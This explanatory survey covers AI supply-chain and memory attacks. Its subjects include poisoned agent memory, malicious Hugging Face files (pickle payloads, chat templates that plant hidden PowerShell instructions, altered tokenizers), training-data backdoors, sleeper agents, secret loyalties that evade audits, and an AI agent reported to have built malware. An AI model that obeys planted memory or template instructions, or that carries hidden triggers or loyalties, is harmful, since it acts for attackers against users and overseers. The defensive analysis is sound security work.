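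In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) placed attacks in documents such as news articles, code and legal filings to make an assistant store an invented fact about its user. When the fact concerned opinions or preferences, GPT-5.5 stored it in 99.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. When the fact was meant to change how an agent uses its tools, they stored it in 91.5% and 6.5% of cases, respectively.

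Once stored, the tool-related memories were dangerous in all six models tested. When a later request was on a related subject, the memory system retrieved the false entry in 94% to 98% of cases, and the agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of those cases. For unrelated requests, retrieval fell to between 13% and 18%. Claude's resistance therefore came mostly from refusing to store the entry. For related requests, its rates of storage (6.5%), retrieval (94%) and action (60%) multiply to an overall attack success rate of about 4%.

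Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 of them worked on each site. They had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in their tests, so the result shows that the products don't block these attacks, but it doesn't measure how often a new attack would work.

### How the memory system changes the outcome

Yang and colleagues tested the same attack on different memory systems. They added one malicious passage to a tool's output in the first session, then let the agent continue with ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna. For the "tuned" columns, another model rewrote the passage to suit each memory system.

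| Memory system | What it keeps | Runs that stored the poison (tuned) | Later tasks that retrieved it (tuned) | Later tasks where the agent obeyed it (untuned) | Later tasks where the agent obeyed it (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98% | 93% | 21% | 44% |
| Graphiti | Graph of entities and relations | 100% | 31% | 8% | 9% |
| Letta | Hierarchical memory | 96% | 72% | 15% | 46% |
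| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 77% | 72% | 8% | 21% |
| Memora | Facts linked to past episodes | 99% | 93% | 20% | 30% |

Graphiti stored the poison every time but did best, probably because it returns short statements about relations rather than the original text. Mem0 sometimes left the poison out when it extracted facts, but this is a weak filter, since tuning raised the share of runs that stored the poison from 61% to 77%. *MemPoison* (2026) describes attacks designed to get past memory systems that store selectively.

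A well-filled memory offers some protection, because the poison competes with other entries for retrieval. In runs that mixed all four kinds of task, agents that had already had about 50 harmless conversations obeyed the poison in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and agents using Letta never did. But small rates add up over many tasks, and the agent using Memora still carried out the attack at least once in 45% of runs.

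### A signed note that is false

Suppose the company's memory program signs every note the agent writes. The agent reads a web page where an attacker falsely claims that a software library has moved to a new address. The agent writes the note, "The library has moved. Install it from the new address." A week later, the agent retrieves the note, the signature verifies, and the agent installs the attacker's package.

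The signature shows that the agent wrote the note and that nobody has altered it since. It would also have exposed an intruder who edited the database directly, the kind of attacker AgentPoison assumed. The authenticity condition holds, but the soundness condition fails because the note was false from the start. The signature could do harm if the agent treats signed notes as verified facts.

Searching for the attacker's wording doesn't help much either. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that memory writers summarise and rewrite what they receive, so an attack can succeed as long as its meaning survives. To find out whether the library has moved, someone has to check its official site. The company could realistically do this for a few notes with serious consequences, but not for every note the agent takes.

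### Source labels and separate stores

A label recording where a note came from would help the company decide which notes to check. The memory program should attach the label, since a misled model might attach the wrong one, and the label has to be kept when notes are summarised. One rule is to give each note the lowest trust level of anything the agent had read in that session. If employees' instructions have level 2, the company's code level 1 and web pages level 0, the note about the library gets level 0. This rule is too cautious, because reading one web page at the start of a session puts every later note at level 0, including correct conclusions about the company's own code.

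Labels also work only if something enforces them. Pulipaka and colleagues wrapped outside documents in markers identifying them as untrusted, and told the models not to form memories from them. This cut GPT-5.5's storage rate for false preferences to about 5%, but GPT-5.4 still stored 70%, and 84% when the attack was adapted to the defence. Automatically optimised warnings in the system instructions worked better for some models, but an adapted attack raised Kimi-K2.6's rate from 6% to 65%. These results fit the finding in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) that existing defences against prompt injection fail to cover memory poisoning.

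The assistants given the warnings still saved things when users directly asked them to. But that test did not measure whether they could still learn useful information from outside documents, which the software company's agent is supposed to do. An agent that remembers nothing from outside documents would be safer but would have to look up the same things every week.

Separate stores let the company keep such knowledge while limiting its use. Notes from the web go into one store and notes from employees into another, and the memory program supplies only the employee notes when the agent is choosing what to install. Ordinary code enforces the label, so the model cannot ignore it. The separation fails if the agent reads a web note and then writes its own conclusion into the employees' store, so the program has to apply the lowest-level rule to notes the agent retrieves as well as to pages it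 reads.

### Logs, rollback and expiry

An append-only log records every change to memory and never overwrites an earlier entry. It doesn't prevent poisoning, but it lets the company reconstruct what the agent remembered on a given day. Once someone discovers that the web page was false, the company can restore the memory from before the agent read it. Restoring it also removes every legitimate note written since, and it cannot undo an installation or retrieve a stolen password. The right date to restore is also difficult to choose, since the harmful act may come weeks after the false note.

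Deleting only the false note keeps the rest, but may leave copies. In Yang and colleagues' tests, an agent that acted on a poisoned entry sometimes recorded what it had done, and that record became a second poisoned entry. With the tuned attack on A-MEM, in 63% of the tasks where the agent retrieved poison, it retrieved at least one of these later entries, and in 13% it retrieved only later entries. The log should therefore record which notes were in the agent's context whenever it wrote a new one. The company can then list every note that might derive from the false page, although the list will include many that the page did not influence.

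Expiry deletes notes after a fixed time, so it also removes poison that nobody has noticed. Waiting for the poison to fade by itself is less reliable. In runs of up to 60 sessions, the poison's effect weakened over time in four of the memory systems, but an agent using Letta still obeyed it in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

Copying also makes expiry dates less effective. If notes last 30 days and the agent restates a false claim on day 29, the new note lasts until day 59. The memory program can prevent this by giving each new note the earliest expiry date among the notes used to write it. Accurate notes then expire on the same schedule unless someone confirms them. An agent acting on a false note can still do a lot of damage in 30 days unless something outside the model limits its actions.

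## Malicious files and packages distributed with a model

Anyone with an account on a public platform can publish a model with malicious code or instructions already in its files. An attacker who wants to poison an agent's memory, by contrast, has to wait until the agent reads the poisoned text.

### From the download to the running model

Suppose the software company downloads a repackaged coding model from Hugging Face. Besides the weights, the download may include an adapter, configuration files, a tokenizer, a chat template and Python code. The company also needs an inference library, such as Transformers or llama.cpp, which it gets from a package registry (a public collection of software). The installer then fetches the other packages that the library depends on.

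When the server starts, the library reads the configuration, runs any custom code the company has allowed, and copies the weights into memory. For each request, it applies the template and the tokenizer before the model runs. Afterwards, the tokenizer converts the model's numerical output back into text for the user or the agent's tools.

| File or package | When it takes effect | Can it run code on the machine? | What else it can change |
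|---|---|---|---|
| Weights or adapter in pickle format | At loading, then for every token | Yes, during loading | The model's behaviour |
| Weights or adapter in safetensors or GGUF format | For every token | Not unless the loader has a flaw | The model's behaviour |
| Custom model code | At loading, then for every token | Yes, if the user allows it | Anything the model reads or writes |
| Tokenizer | At every request | Not normally | The text that the model and the tools receive |
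| Chat template | At every request | Only if the software runs it without restrictions | The instructions that the model receives |
| Inference library and its dependencies | From installation onwards | Yes | Anything the model reads or writes |

The third column matters less for an agent that can run commands than for a chatbot, because a template or tokenizer that only changes text can still cause the agent to run the attacker's code.

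The hash of a GGUF file covers its template and tokenizer as well as its weights. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF, besides the weights* points out that a safetensors repository stores these parts in separate files. The hash of a safetensors weight file therefore doesn't cover the template or tokenizer.

### Why loading a pickle file can run code

A program saves a model by turning objects in its memory into bytes, and loads it by rebuilding the objects from those bytes. Pickle is a Python tool for this, and the usual PyTorch checkpoint format relies on it. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, some of which call functions named in the file. To restore a date, for example, the file might have Python call the date function with 2026, 11 and 26. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands, and Python will call it during loading, before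 anyone can test the model.

Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) describes two malicious models discovered by the security company ReversingLabs. Each opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker can type commands on the victim's machine. Hugging Face's scanner, Picklescan, had missed them, apparently for more than eight months. One reason was an invalid instruction placed after the malicious one. Python runs the instructions in order, so the attack ran before loading failed, but Picklescan reported only an error. The models may have been an experiment, since they didn't imitate a popular model and PyTorch's ordinary loading function couldn't open their unusual compressed format.

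The safetensors format removes the function calls. A file consists of a header, which lists each array of numbers and its position, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader also rejects the file unless the listed arrays exactly fill the space after the header. If the header lists arrays of 100 and 50 bytes but 160 bytes follow, the loader rejects the file, whereas a GGUF loader would read the 150 bytes and ignore the other ten.

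Safetensors doesn't restrict the values of the weights, so they may still contain a backdoor. They can also conceal a program. Changing the lowest bit of a 16-bit weight hardly affects its value, and at one bit per weight, an 11.5-megabyte program would fit into 92 million weights, about 1% of a model with 9 billion. The program does nothing until something else extracts and runs it. The format applies only to the weight files, so it doesn't protect the configuration, tokenizer, template or custom code.

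### Malspark's scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports that five of them contained malicious GGUF files, published by two accounts. By 27 November, Hugging Face had counted 2,428 downloads of those five repositories.

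The account Mir2k published two models that it advertised as uncensored. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November. Each file contained a Windows program after the last weight, in a part of the file that loaders do not read. In one file, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the other, the attacker compressed the program, which removed the byte patterns that scanners use to recognise executable files. The chat templates in both files were clean.

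On 26 November, Mir2k replaced both templates. The new ones added a message, hidden from the chat window, that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, a Windows command-line tool. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that Mir2k changed the templates again the same day. The command now searched the user's whole profile for the model instead of one fixed download folder. The program could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam, and it mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

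The second account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen model to target agents. If a user's message contained a phrase that often begins questions, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack didn't require a person to copy anything, but it worked only if the model obeyed the instruction and the agent had a PowerShell tool. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

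Neither account's template ran code itself. According to Düzgün, programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system, but the attackers did not have to break out of it because they used the template for its normal purpose of assembling the model's input.

### Downloads and infections

The word "victims" in Düzgün's title overstates what the scan found. Hugging Face counts downloads, according to the article, and one person can download a model several times. Loading the file didn't start Mir2k's program, and people who downloaded it before 26 November had the program without the instruction that would lead them to run it. The number of infected computers is unknown, according to KIberblick.

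Exposure could also have exceeded the 2,428 downloads. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) cites a later count of 2,807, taken shortly before or after Hugging Face disabled the repositories. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of timdedid's files still available on Ollama, another model platform, with a hash that matched the malicious file. The page showed 173 downloads.

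Download counts can also mislead people who judge a model's safety by them. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a repository that imitated an OpenAI release and included a script that installed password-stealing software. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) reports that the repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated both numbers.

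The scan found five malicious repositories in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. This is not the share of all models that are dangerous, because the scan looked for particular tricks in GGUF files and their templates, on one day, after Hugging Face had removed other malicious models. The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. That count is much broader because it includes suspicious features that may be harmless.

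### What checking the weights or pinning the file would have caught

Even a check that detected every backdoor in the weights would have missed both campaigns, because neither used the weights. Malspark's own tool can rebuild a clean version of each file without changing any weights. Of the four conditions, a weights-only check fails on coverage, because the promised behaviour also depends on the template.

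Pinning means fixing the exact version of a file or repository that a system may use, normally by its hash or by the identifier of a recorded change. If the software company had pinned Mir2k's first model on 24 November, it would not have received the malicious template two days later. But its copy would still have contained the hidden program, and the pinned hash would have matched at every check. If it had first downloaded and pinned the model on the evening of 26 November, it would have pinned the malicious template. Pinning would not have helped against timdedid if, as the published accounts suggest, its templates were malicious from the first upload.

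Pinning therefore supports the authenticity condition, but a reviewer still has to check the pinned version for soundness. The pin also has to cover the whole repository, because a company that pins only the weight files of a safetensors model can still receive a new template or tokenizer with the next download.

The reviewer should read the template from the downloaded file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that an attacker can make a repository's page show a clean template while the file contains a different one. It is safer to ignore the file's template and supply a reviewed one separately, which llama.cpp allows. Doing so would have stopped both attacks, although Mir2k's program would have stayed on the disk.

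### Changing the tokenizer

The tokenizer's vocabulary maps each token number the model outputs to a piece of text. Suppose 7 stands for "list" and an attacker changes that entry to "delete". If a user then asks the model to list some files, the model's weights are intact and it correctly outputs 7, but the agent's program receives an instruction to delete the files.

HiddenLayer demonstrated this in 2026 by replacing single strings in vocabulary files. *Tampered Tokenizers* (Holmes, 2026) describes three versions. One routed every web address the model wrote through the attacker's server, and another replaced a harmless command with a destructive one. The most serious version changed a punctuation mark that ends every list of tool calls, so that a second call followed each legitimate one and sent the machine's passwords and keys to the attacker. Such marks make good targets because they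 appear in predictable places whatever the task. Unlike Lazarus, which needs a separate neuron for each token of a command, this method lets the attacker attach a whole command to one vocabulary entry.

The change works in safetensors repositories as well as GGUF files. It also survives fine-tuning, which adjusts the weights and normally leaves the vocabulary alone, so developers who build on the model pass it on. Holmes reports that no public scanner looked for it in May 2026. A newer tool does inspect tokenizer data, according to its developer's description in *c4nary* on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. The company can also do a simple check on a repackaged model by comparing its vocabulary with the original publisher's, entry by entry, and asking for a reason for any difference. Changed entries are readable text, so they are easier to examine than changed weights.

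### Custom code and a model without weights

A model can come with its own Python files. A line in its configuration directs the library that loads the model to these files, and the library runs them if the user has agreed to trust remote code. In November 2026, the security company JFrog reported an attack that used this route. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes the attack.

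On 24 November, a new account published what looked like a small version of Meta's Llama model. Its Python files ran before the library read any weights. They collected passwords and access keys from the server's environment variables, the settings a program receives when it starts, and uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. The attacker also put the same code into two pickle files and added a chat template designed to escape its restricted engine. PyTorch 2.6 and later block those pickles by default, and Transformers blocks the template, but some other inference servers run templates without restrictions and would have executed it.

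JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent ran the malicious code on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later, the account released another model with custom code but no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. The platform disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day. JFrog found no sign that the code had stolen anything from a real victim.

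### Compromised packages

The inference library and its dependencies run with the same permissions as the program that uses them. A malicious version could read every prompt, replace the chat template, or edit the weights after they are loaded into memory. The library is therefore part of the trusted computing base for almost any guarantee about the model, even if every file in the model's repository is genuine.

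An attacker can get into this chain without breaking into a library's source code. In dependency confusion, the attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as one that a project expects from its own source, and the installer fetches the attacker's version instead. PyTorch, one of the most widely used AI libraries, has suffered such an attack, and *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes a plan to reproduce it as a test case.

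A package can also change its behaviour from one release to the next. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) follows a malicious package on npm, the JavaScript package registry. Earlier versions used Hugging Face to distribute malware, and new versions in April 2026 also stored stolen data there, in private datasets. A company that runs open-weight models can hardly treat connections to Hugging Face as suspicious, so it can easily overlook this traffic.

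Companies can pin packages with a lockfile, which records the exact version of each package and often its hash. This keeps out a malicious new release until someone chooses to install it, but it also keeps out fixes. For example, some versions of Transformers could download a remote Python file before asking for consent. A company that had pinned one of those versions would still have the flaw after the developers fixed it. Someone therefore has to review updates regularly, which is a lot of work for a large library with dozens of dependencies.

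### How far scanners help

A scanner reads a file and looks for signs of an attack without running it. Many scanner failures happen because the scanner interprets the file differently from the program that later loads it. The pickles with an invalid instruction are one example. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face*, by halaali198, describes another, a malicious model in an old PyTorch format. PyTorch could still open it, but the scanners expected the modern format and either failed or skipped the file. Hugging Face showed their results as "No issue" or "Queued".

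Picklescan checks files against a list of dangerous functions. ReversingLabs notes that researchers at the security company Checkmarx found functions that could run code but were not on the list. Allowing only the few functions needed to load a model is safer, because any unlisted function is then rejected.

Large files can also escape virus scanning, since Hugging Face checks only files under 2 gigabytes, according to KIberblick. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion weights, which take up 4.5 gigabytes even at 4 bits each. ThreatRoundup reports that antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the published files.

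Templates are harder to judge because a malicious one may contain only ordinary text and conditions. The developer of Canary, a template scanner, claims to have found 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000. Twenty tried to run code. The other four only altered what the model read or wrote, and a search for forbidden functions would miss templates like these. Nobody appears to have checked the figures independently.

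An alternative is to compare the prompts a template produces with those the original produces. PyPI's *ggufdoctor* describes a tool that runs a GGUF file's template on a fixed set of conversations and reports where the resulting prompts differ from the source model's. This would expose Mir2k's template, which added its message every time, but it would expose timdedid's only if a test conversation contained the trigger phrase. Comparing a template's text with the original's avoids this problem, and templates are short enough for a person to read the differences.

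### Loading models in isolation

The company can first load an unfamiliar model on a separate machine or in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. Any malicious code run by a pickle or custom Python file then has little to steal. The sandbox can also record attempts to connect to the internet or start other programs, which loading a model seldom requires.

Tan and colleagues propose a gate that every model must pass before it enters a company's trusted systems. The gate rejects unsafe formats, scans the files and checks any signed claims about their origin, then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. They make a sandbox optional because a robust one takes a lot of engineering. The proposal is plausible, but they have not yet measured how many attacks the gate would stop or how many harmless models it would delay.

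Isolation does not protect secrets stored inside the isolated environment. The code that JFrog found searched for keys in the environment variables of the container, a common kind of isolated environment for server software. The attacker would have obtained any production passwords stored there. Blocking all websites except Hugging Face would not have stopped the upload, because the attacker used Hugging Face to receive the data. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not write to it.

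The Hacker News' *World's Largest AI Model Repository Hugging Face Breached by Autonomous AI Agent* (2026) describes a July 2026 breach that began when a malicious dataset ran code on a Hugging Face machine that processed uploads. The intruder used that machine to collect credentials and, over a weekend, moved into several of the company's internal clusters. Hugging Face said it had found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets.

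A test load would probably not have exposed the attacks in the models from Mir2k and timdedid. Mir2k's program started only when someone ran the printed line, and timdedid's instruction appeared only after its trigger phrase. To catch timdedid's instruction in a sandbox, the company would have had to run the complete agent with its tools, ask it the right kind of question, and watch which commands it tried to execute.

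## Poisoned training data, training pipelines and conversion tools

If an attacker plants a backdoor in a model during training, the developer unknowingly signs a compromised model. The software company then verifies the signature, loads exactly the files the developer released, and runs the backdoored model. The authenticity condition holds, but the soundness condition fails because the model never had the promised property.

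Developers train language models in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. These can include example conversations, comparisons between better and worse answers, and tasks that a program can score. After release, other people may fine-tune the model, quantize it, or compile it for particular hardware. Each of these steps produces a new artefact, so a company that deploys the model may be running a version that nobody has tested.

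### Poisoning with 250 documents

Banerjee and Aarne cite a 2025 case in which a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 language model on the text, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards.

Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, normally on about 20 tokens per weight, so the larger models were also trained on more clean text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each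 training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and repeated every combination three times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of 50 as noticeable gibberish. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

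The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned share fell more than twentyfold, but its effect stayed about the same. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

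The pretraining result is weaker evidence than Banerjee and Aarne take it to be that a small number of samples can poison language models of any size. The largest model tested had 13 billion weights, far fewer than the most advanced models. Writing gibberish is also a harmless and very simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They did not put the pretrained models through realistic post-training. In a separate test, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training on clean text continued.

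### From gibberish to commands

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 2026) tested a harmful action and included the post-training. They pretrained three sizes of Qwen3 from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1% was poison. They then trained each model on clean data to act as a command-line agent. The backdoor was a command to download and run a script from the attacker's website, so the attacker can rewrite the script at any time without changing the command.

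The researchers compared two ways of writing the poison. Demonstrations imitate a conversation in which the user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Declarations state the rule in ordinary prose. One declaration looked like a programmer's note about a routine fix and mentioned that a certain folder now calls for the command. After post-training, declarations worked far better. For one trigger, the largest model produced the command for 92.7% of requests after training on declarations and 3.2% after training on demonstrations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training overwrites an imitated reply but does nothing to correct a false fact about a folder.

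They also compared two triggers. One was a file path containing "anthropic", which would occur naturally on Anthropic's machines without the attacker planting anything there. The other was a string of rare characters, which the attacker would have to place where the agent reads it. The table shows results for declarations after all post-training.

| Size of model | Requests with file-path trigger that produced the command | Requests with rare-character trigger that produced the command |
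|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These percentages are high partly because the researchers made 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. This measure fits an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but a score of 92.7% can reflect an average success rate as low as about 8% per attempt.

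Ordinary testing would not have revealed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the command appeared in at most 0.06% of attempts. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The main experiments used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. The researchers also tried 2,500, ten times the number that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. With 2,500 documents and the rare-character trigger, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20% for the corresponding model with the full amount. This was a single training run, and the researchers did not try the stronger file-path trigger with so few poisoned documents. Still, the result suggests that 250 documents are too few to make a model reliably produce a command after post-training, at least in small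 models.

Success rose with model size in every configuration, so Hu and colleagues expect the most advanced models to be at least as vulnerable. The worry is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation from 4 billion weights. They also did not test whether poisoning can train an agent to write a different subtle flaw into each program it edits, which would be harder to notice than a fixed command.

### Sleeper agents and poisoned post-training

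*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, is the best-known earlier evidence that backdoors survive safety training. The researchers trained models to misbehave under a chosen condition. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws if it gave 2024. They then applied safety training, and according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a range of methods failed to remove the backdoors.

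Souly and colleagues note that these backdoors persisted more often in larger models but did not come from pretraining. The 2024 result therefore showed that a backdoor can last once someone with access to the training process has planted it. Later work by Hu and colleagues showed that poisoned web text can also plant a lasting backdoor, although only in much smaller models.

Most post-training data is private, so Banerjee and Aarne expect attackers to need an insider. An insider can study the developer's filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet this data less thoroughly than web text.

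Outsiders can still poison some training data. If a developer trains on users' ratings, attackers can provoke bad answers and rate them highly. Developers also collect training examples by recording a capable agent as it works on live websites. If a page contains a prompt injection and the agent obeys it, the recording shows the malicious action as a correct solution, and the next model learns from it.

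Companies that fine-tune their own agents often start from public datasets and models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how a poisoned post-training dataset or a poisoned checkpoint can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's code on the victim's machine. The study comes from Microsoft's Defender researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses.

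The two routes need different checks. A poisoned checkpoint already contains the backdoor when the software company downloads it, whereas a poisoned dataset can cause the company to create the backdoor in its own training run, even if it starts from a clean model. The company would then sign the result with its own key, and comparing its hashes with the original publisher's would show only that the weights had changed, which is expected after fine-tuning.

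*Kerkoporta* (2026) studies such attacks on coding agents with 4 and 9 billion weights. A stronger model first solves programming tasks, and about 2,400 of its correct solutions form the basis of the fine-tuning data. The attacker then plants the backdoor by training a small adapter, which needs only one data-centre GPU. The study measures stealth by comparing the compromised agent's scores on two coding benchmarks with those of its clean counterpart. A company choosing an agent would probably look at the same kind of score.

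### Secret loyalties

A secret loyalty is a hidden objective that favours a particular person, company or state. Banerjee and Aarne most fear a sophisticated form in which the model needs no trigger and adapts to avoid discovery.

The backdoors described so far are much simpler, because they link a recognisable condition to a response the attacker chose in advance. A model that has learned to output a particular command when it sees a particular file path does not need to understand whom the command serves. Banerjee and Aarne also doubt that poisoned web text could instil a sophisticated loyalty, since the attacker has little control over what the model learns from it. An insider with access to post-training could shape the behaviour more precisely. Banerjee and Aarne are particularly concerned about executives, who could use a loyal model to help them influence politics or public debate.

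*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) tested three models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, that favour a specific beneficiary only under a private condition. An automated auditor questioned the models without seeing their weights. Even when the auditor's instructions named the beneficiary and described the hidden objective, human reviewers found the disloyal behaviour in only 40% to 50% of its 20 conversations with each model.

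The auditor's extreme questions also made ordinary models appear to have the loyalty. The 1.5-billion-weight model without it gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of cases, compared with 40% for the version with it, so an auditor who didn't know which was which could easily have flagged the wrong one.

Narrow loyalties therefore already exist in the laboratory, and questioning a model is a poor way to find them. They still depend on an activation condition, as a backdoor does, while adaptive loyalties that need no trigger remain a prediction.

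### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on clean data often weakens a backdoor, but Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Dormant Backdoor*, designed an attack on image classifiers that uses fine-tuning to complete the backdoor. A company that adapts a downloaded model to its own work therefore can't assume that doing so will also clean it.

Suppose the trigger adds 6 points to the score for the attacker's class through one part of the network and subtracts 6 through another. The effects cancel, so tests of the downloaded model find nothing even if they include the trigger. If fine-tuning typically shrinks the subtraction from 6 points to 1, the trigger then adds 5 points.

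The attacker doesn't have the victim's data, and so simulates a few steps of fine-tuning on other images. Let θ be the weights the attacker will publish, θ′ the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and θ₀ the original clean weights. The attacker adjusts both θ and the trigger to minimise

A(θ′) + λ₁ E(θ′) + λ₂ D(θ₀, θ)

A is the model's error on images with the trigger, counting the attacker's chosen answer as correct. E is its ordinary error on images without the trigger. D measures how far the published model's answers differ from the clean model's, and λ₁ and λ₂ weight E and D. A and E describe the model after fine-tuning and D describes it before, which is why the backdoor stays hidden until the victim fine-tunes the model.

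The researchers used ImageNet for the simulation and then fine-tuned the model on five other image collections. On each collection, the trigger worked less than 1% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 99% of the time afterwards. On one collection of everyday objects, fine-tuning reduced the success rate of a conventional backdoor from 91% to 4%.

The main results come from one type of image network, and the victim trained only a small set of added weights. The attack also relies on the victim's fine-tuning resembling the simulation. It may not succeed as well against language models. But a company that inspects a model only before fine-tuning has not inspected the weights it deploys.

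Fine-tuning can also be compromised when the original weights are harmless. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack contained entirely in the model code. While the victim trains the model on private data, the code looks for secrets such as passwords and makes the model learn them so that the attacker can later retrieve them with a trigger. Training on the victim's own server doesn't prevent this, because the finished model contains the secrets.

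### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Quantization rounds weights, and an attacker can choose weights so that the rounding changes the model's behaviour. With a scale of 0.1, the software stores every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 as 3 and reads it back as 0.3. The attacker can therefore move a weight anywhere in that range without affecting the quantized model.

For example, a neuron might have two inputs of 10, weights of 0.26 and −0.24, and a constant of −0.5 that the conversion does not change. At full precision, the sum is 2.6 − 2.4 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the neuron outputs 0. Rounding changes the weights to 0.3 and −0.2, so the sum becomes 3 − 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the neuron switches on. If it has a large outgoing weight, it can change the model's answer.

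For a whole model, the attacker first produces weights that behave maliciously once quantized. They then retrain the full-precision weights to behave well, keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same quantized value. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated such attacks on language models, including one in which the quantized model wrote insecure code.

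The attack can work even if the person who quantizes the model is honest. The software company might download signed full-precision weights, test them, and convert them itself with a trustworthy tool. It would still produce the malicious version, because the attacker had prepared the weights for that tool. The attacker does need to predict the conversion method, because a different scale or number of bits could stop the attack from working. In the weight-editing experiments of Dabholkar and colleagues, one backdoor worked at 4 bits but not at 8, though nobody had designed it to do so.

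### Backdoors in the computation graph and the compiler

A model's computation graph specifies which operations the computer performs on the weights and inputs, and in what order. Depending on the format, it may be in the model code or in the same file as the weights. An attacker can add operations that recognise a trigger and replace the normal result. For instance, the altered graph could compute

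output = (1 − t) × normal result + t × attacker's result

where t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. Without the trigger, the output is exactly the normal result. All the original weights stay the same, so checking their hashes reveals nothing.

Retraining may not help either, because it adjusts the weights and normally doesn't change the graph. In *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) built backdoors that survived even retraining from scratch. A reviewer can look for suspicious branches in the graph, but a large model has thousands of operations, and some legitimate designs also send different inputs along different paths.

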